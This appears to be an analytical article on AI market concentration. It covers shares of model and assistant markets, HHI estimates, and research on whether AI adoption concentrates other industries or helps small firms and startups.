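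Surveys of business customers are another source of market shares. Some of the most quoted come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and benefits if customers and investors believe that Anthropic is ahead. Its figures may still be right, but a claim about Anthropic's lead is stronger if someone without a stake has found the same thing.

Company accounts do not yet provide enough information to calculate market shares. Anthropic now publishes its revenue, but Google does not report Gemini revenue separately from its other cloud and subscription income. When shares are hard to measure, the merger guidelines allow authorities to count significant competitors instead. Authorities could start with the OECD's eight developers, but would have to remove any whose models few customers would accept as a substitute.

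### Assistants

Consumers have fewer popular assistants to choose from than programmers have models. In Comscore's estimates for seven assistants in the United States, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. If the other five split the rest equally, the HHI fell from about 5,220 to 3,480. Despite this rapid fall, the HHI is still almost twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

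Most of the share ChatGPT lost went to Google. A gain by Google affects the HHI in the same way as a gain by a startup, although Google has far stronger distribution. The OECD's main concern about applications is that advantages such as default settings, bundles and the difficulty of switching could let one firm take over a whole category of use. ChatGPT's shrinking share is evidence against this so far, but Google could come to dominate if its gains continue.

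Comscore's seven assistants do not include the AI answers in Google's search engine. Suppose Google's search engine gave AI answers to as many questions as all seven assistants combined. Counting those answers would raise Google's share to 65%, lower ChatGPT's to 25%, and raise the HHI from 3,480 to about 4,870. Whether ChatGPT or Google leads the market therefore depends on whether a search page that answers questions counts as an assistant.

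## Does the use of AI concentrate other industries?

A concentrated market for AI models need not make other industries more concentrated, because furniture makers, hospitals and online shops can all buy AI from the same few developers. The effect on an industry depends on whether AI helps its leading firm more than the smaller competitors. In the 2010s AI seems to have helped the leaders more, since American industries that hired more AI specialists became more concentrated. That link has since faded, and generative AI has probably helped many small firms to start. Nobody has yet shown that these firms are taking much business from the leaders.

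### AI in the 2010s favoured large firms

Before ChatGPT, a firm that wanted AI often had to build it. A clothing retailer might hire specialists to train a model on its own sales records to predict how many coats each shop would need. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of investment by the share of a firm's workers who had AI skills. They studied listed American companies in the Compustat database from 2010 to 2018.

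Industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated, according to a summary in Cai, Gu and colleagues' *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025). Firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by launching more new products, and this growth was mostly among larger firms.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, repeats the test of concentration with a different measure of AI use, the share of a firm's job ads that ask for AI skills. In a comparison of 88 industries, where the share of ads asking for AI skills rose by one standard deviation more, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about eight percentage points more, and the HHI by about 30% more.

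For 2019 to 2025, the same calculation gives 0.1 percentage points and 0.6%, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. A difference in the HHI of more than about 9% would be hard to reconcile with these data, even allowing for sampling error.

Neither study of concentration proves that AI caused it, since a firm that is already outgrowing its rivals can more easily afford AI specialists. Compustat also leaves out most small firms, because they are private. If listed furniture makers lost customers to private workshops, each one's share of sales among listed companies might not change.

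### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built an economic model that could explain why the link faded. In the model, more productive firms are larger. Any firm can use AI after paying a fixed cost for things like training staff, securing data and reorganising work.

Suppose adopting AI costs a firm $50,000 a year and cuts its other costs by 5%. A firm with other costs of $10 million a year saves $500,000, so it adopts AI. A firm with other costs of $400,000 would save only $20,000, so it doesn't. Large firms therefore adopt first.

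If AI becomes cheaper or better, the large firms that already use it produce more cheaply and gain market share. Some smaller firms also find that AI is now worth its fixed cost, adopt it, and win back some of that share. The first effect is stronger when few firms use AI, so concentration rises until adoption is wide enough for the second effect to outweigh it, and then falls.

In an example of the pattern that is not from the paper, an industry has one large firm with sales of 40, three medium firms with sales of 12 each and six small firms with sales of 4 each. AI raises the sales of any firm that uses it by 25%, without taking sales from the others.

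| Firms using AI | Large firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2,128 |
| The large firm | 45.5% | 2,502 |
| The large and medium firms | 42% | 2,310 |
| All ten | 40% | 2,128 |

Wide adoption here only reverses the earlier increase in concentration. For concentration to end up lower than before AI, small firms would have to gain proportionally more than large ones. A forecast that concentration will fall from today's level can therefore be correct even if large firms have gained from AI overall.

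#### The forecast

Firooz and colleagues set up their model to roughly match the current American economy. In a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 18% of businesses used AI, and these businesses accounted for 32% of employment, compared with 15.2% and 33.8% in the model. In the model, concentration peaks at an adoption rate of about 15%. Actual adoption is already higher, so the researchers forecast that concentration will fall as more firms adopt AI.

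The forecast depends on the small gap between current AI adoption and the level at which concentration peaks, both of which are uncertain. The model places today's economy almost exactly at the peak, where the curve is nearly flat, so the next few percentage points of adoption should change concentration very little. Estimates of current adoption also vary widely, and in a survey of senior executives in four countries from about the same time, around 70% of firms used AI. Fitting the model to that figure would imply much lower adoption costs and could move the peak.

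Profit margins could rise even if concentration fell. If adoption spreads because AI becomes cheaper, firms that use it have lower costs and pass on only part of the saving, so the average markup of prices over costs keeps rising. If it spreads because the fixed cost of adopting it falls, markups rise at first and later decline. In American data, industries that increased their AI hiring more also had larger increases in markups, both before and after 2019. Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has spread mainly because it has become cheaper and better.

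#### When firms can use their own data

A large retailer has more sales records than a small one, which might give it a permanent advantage. The main version of the model leaves this out, partly because many firms are still reluctant to give AI their private data. In another version, a firm's own data makes its AI more effective, with a weight of 30% for the data and 70% for the AI system. Concentration still rises and then falls in this version. Small firms also produce data as they sell, so those that adopt AI benefit from their data too.

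This result is less reassuring than it may seem because the model compares final outcomes without modeling the time it takes to reach them. A retailer that adopts AI five years before its rivals can spend those years collecting data, winning customers and improving its products. The model also fixes the number of firms outside the AI industry. Its "new adopters" are existing firms that start using AI, so it can't show whether AI helps people start new firms.

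### New firms in China

Cai and colleagues studied this using 12.8 million company registrations in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the mainland into hexagonal cells of about five square kilometres. In 10,183 of these cells, about 6%, somebody had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. The researchers expected people in those cells to be quicker to use generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, but some people reached it by other routes, and Chinese developers soon released similar products.

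The method compares changes within the same city. Suppose new registrations rise from 20 to 28 a quarter in a cell with AI patents, and from 6 to 9 in a cell without them. The estimated effect is the first increase minus the second, or five extra firms a quarter. Cai and colleagues found an effect of roughly that size, which adds up to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter across all the cells with AI patents, or 6.0% of all new firms in China.

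China lifted its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, which could also explain the effect. Reopening would probably have brought more new firms to busy districts than to quiet ones, and busy districts have more patents, both in AI and in other fields. But when Cai and colleagues sorted the cells by their non-AI patents instead, the effect largely disappeared. Leaving out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong made little difference to the main result.

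All of the increase came from small firms, which the study defines as those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Registrations of larger firms fell. Some of this shift may reflect founders registering less capital for firms of the same size, because since July 2024 Chinese law has required shareholders to pay in their registered capital within five years. However, the shift began well before then.

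Other details fit the idea that AI does work that founders once needed partners or staff to do. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller management teams, and more of their founders were starting a company for the first time. The increase in new firms was largest in industries such as retail, business services and online platforms, while construction and manufacturing had slightly fewer.

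#### What registrations leave out

Cai and colleagues conclude that generative AI favours competition. It does seem to make starting a firm easier, but a firm's registration doesn't show whether it found customers or survived two years. If AI lets less experienced people start companies, more of them may fail.

Even new firms that survive may hardly affect the leaders. Suppose 100 new firms, each with sales of 0.01, join the ten firms in the earlier example before any of them uses AI. The large firm's share falls only from 40% to 39.6%. The new firms may also be serving new customers or taking business from other small firms. A study would need to track incumbents' sales to show that new firms are displacing them.

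A successful new firm may not stay independent. Cai and colleagues cite Cursor as a company that grew quickly with few staff, but SpaceX now owns it.

### AI that arrives ready to use

Sales records are a better measure of whether small firms grow. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a leading Chinese shopping platform that in 2024 added AI to the software its sellers use to run their shops. The AI writes product listings, edits pictures, compares a shop with its competitors and helps with customer service. Sellers get a free month and then pay 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

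Barwick and colleagues compared sellers that adopted the AI with similar sellers that didn't, all with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains. They conclude that AI also enlarged the market, rather than only shifting sales to adopters from other shops on the platform. Sales by existing sellers, the number of new sellers and the number of new products all increased more in the types of goods where buyers and sellers had lacked good information.

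In terms of the San Francisco model, the platform has removed most of the fixed cost. It developed the AI once and spread the expense over all its sellers, so a shop with two employees needs no specialists. The study didn't cover large brands, so it can't show whether small sellers gained ground on them.

The platform that connects sellers with buyers may benefit most, because sellers have one more reason to stay and the platform could later raise its fees. Retail could then become less concentrated among sellers while more of the profit goes to the platform.

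Cheap access to AI doesn't guarantee equal benefits. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which an AI business adviser helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. Both groups received similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it.

### Building AI and using it

A firm that develops AI can have something its competitors lack, but AI that a firm buys is usually available to its competitors too. The OECD study *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris et al., 2026) therefore separates developers from users, and generative AI from older kinds.

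Firms that adopted non-generative AI had no significant increase in market power. For generative AI, the study looks at firms' exposure to the technology, which is weaker evidence than outcomes after adoption. The study finds opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities.

Developing AI is more clearly linked to concentration than using it is. Where a few firms do most of the AI innovation, sales are also more concentrated. Firms that patent AI inventions have raised their markups faster, especially in information and communications technology, where firms sell AI. Calligaris and colleagues also find that large incumbents often buy AI startups.

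The result for non-generative AI seems to contradict Babina and colleagues, who studied the same kind of technology, but the two studies measured different things. A company with many AI specialists is probably building its own systems, which makes it closer to what the OECD calls a developer, while Calligaris and colleagues' adopters include firms that only bought a product. Market power and concentration also differ, since a firm can gain market share by cutting its prices.

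### What AI suppliers charge their users

Everything so far depends on small firms being able to afford AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what happens if a supplier has the power to set the price of AI. In the paper's model, a monopolist can charge firms a usage fee for each unit they produce with AI, and an access fee that stays the same however much they produce.

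This example uses their formulas with invented numbers. Customers spend $100 million a year on an industry's products. Each firm sells at 25% above its unit cost, so a fifth of its revenue is left to cover fixed costs of $200,000 a year. The industry therefore has room for 100 firms. Producing a unit takes $14 of labour without AI and $8 with it. For simplicity, wages and total spending stay the same.

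| Situation | Unit cost | Price | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $14 | $17.50 | 100 |
| Usage fee of $2 | $10 | $12.50 | 100 |
| Usage fee of $6 | $14 | $17.50 | 100 |
| Usage fee of $5, access fee of $69,000 | $13 | $16.25 | 74 |

At a usage fee of $6, the supplier takes the whole saving. AI has replaced workers, but customers pay as much as before. The supplier can't charge more, because firms would go back to producing without AI.

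If a regulator limits the usage fee to $5, the supplier can add an access fee of up to about $69,000 before firms would do better without AI. Customers then pay $1.25 less per unit, but the industry can support only 74 firms. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue that regulators should watch both fees.

In this model, workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". When firms adopt AI, the workers it replaces move to other industries, where the extra competition for jobs lowers their pay. If the AI supplier then raises its fees a little, firms keep using AI. The displaced workers don't get their old jobs back, and they pay more for what they buy.

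An access fee is also a fixed cost of adoption, and a fixed cost is what keeps small firms from using AI in the San Francisco model. All firms in Athey and Scott Morton's model are the same size, but in practice a fixed cost of $69,000 would deter a small workshop much more than a large manufacturer. High access fees could therefore stop AI from spreading to smaller firms, whose adoption would reduce concentration. In Firooz and colleagues' model, a small tax on the revenue of firms that use AI similarly raises concentration.

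Athey and Scott Morton assume that the supplier is foreign, so its profits leave the country. This fits most countries better than the United States. They also assume that the supplier is a monopoly, but model developers now compete with each other. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that consumers switch between AI services readily enough to limit what providers can charge.

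Developers currently earn most of their money from businesses through usage charges, which burden small users less than an access fee would. However, Anthropic offers lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend, which may favour large firms much as an access fee would.

### How the findings fit together

#### Time

Firooz and colleagues suggest that the link between AI and concentration faded because adoption became wider, but the timing doesn't fit well. In late 2023 the Census Bureau's survey put adoption below 5%, although its question was narrower then. American adoption was therefore probably below 15% for most of 2019 to 2025, and the model predicts rising concentration below that turning point.

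A change in how firms get AI may explain more. Job advertisements were a reasonable measure of AI use when most firms had to build their own systems. Barwick and colleagues point out that a five-person firm that uses AI to write its product listings posts no advertisement for AI specialists. As more firms buy ready-made AI, job advertisements become a worse measure of which industries use it, and the link between AI hiring and concentration would weaken even if AI still helped large firms.

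#### Firm size

The definition of a small firm also differs between the studies. Small firms in Compustat are listed companies that may have hundreds of employees, while those in Cai and colleagues' data are often one person with a new registration. AI could help the largest firms overtake medium ones and also help individuals start businesses in the same industry.

Suppose that in the earlier ten-firm industry, the large firm's share of sales rises from 40% to 45%, while the three medium firms' combined share falls from 36% to 25%. The number of small firms grows from six to 60, and their combined share rises from 24% to 30%. The HHI still rises, from 2,128 to about 2,250. Concentration can therefore increase during a boom in new firms, with medium firms losing share to both large and small ones.

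Larger firms are still more likely to use AI. According to OECD figures reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026, 20% of all firms used AI in 2025, compared with more than 52% of large firms. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found the same pattern across 15 countries, and showed that the gap isn't just because large firms are in industries that use more AI.

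#### Kind of AI

Generative AI is probably spreading to small firms more easily than older kinds of AI did. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France about a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, say it costs little to start using, unlike older, predictive AI. Two-thirds of the firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, though mainly for support work.

The AI that is easiest to adopt may not be the AI that raises firms' productivity most. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that image recognition and business process automation had the strongest links with output per worker in European data. A factory that uses image recognition to find faulty parts needs cameras, examples of faults and a changed production line, whereas a shop owner can get a product description from a chatbot within minutes.

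AI agents could raise the fixed cost again. The OECD expects the largest productivity gains to come from building AI into a firm's core work, which requires skills, good data and reorganisation. Large firms can spread those costs over more sales. Small firms may depend on a supplier to do the work, as the Chinese platform did for its sellers.

Tax records could help settle how much AI changes concentration, because they cover private and new firms as well as listed ones. Researchers could link them to data on each firm's AI spending, then follow entrants and incumbents for several years. If generative AI is weakening leading firms, their share of sales should fall most in the industries where small firms adopted it fastest, and many of the firms founded since 2022 should still be in business.
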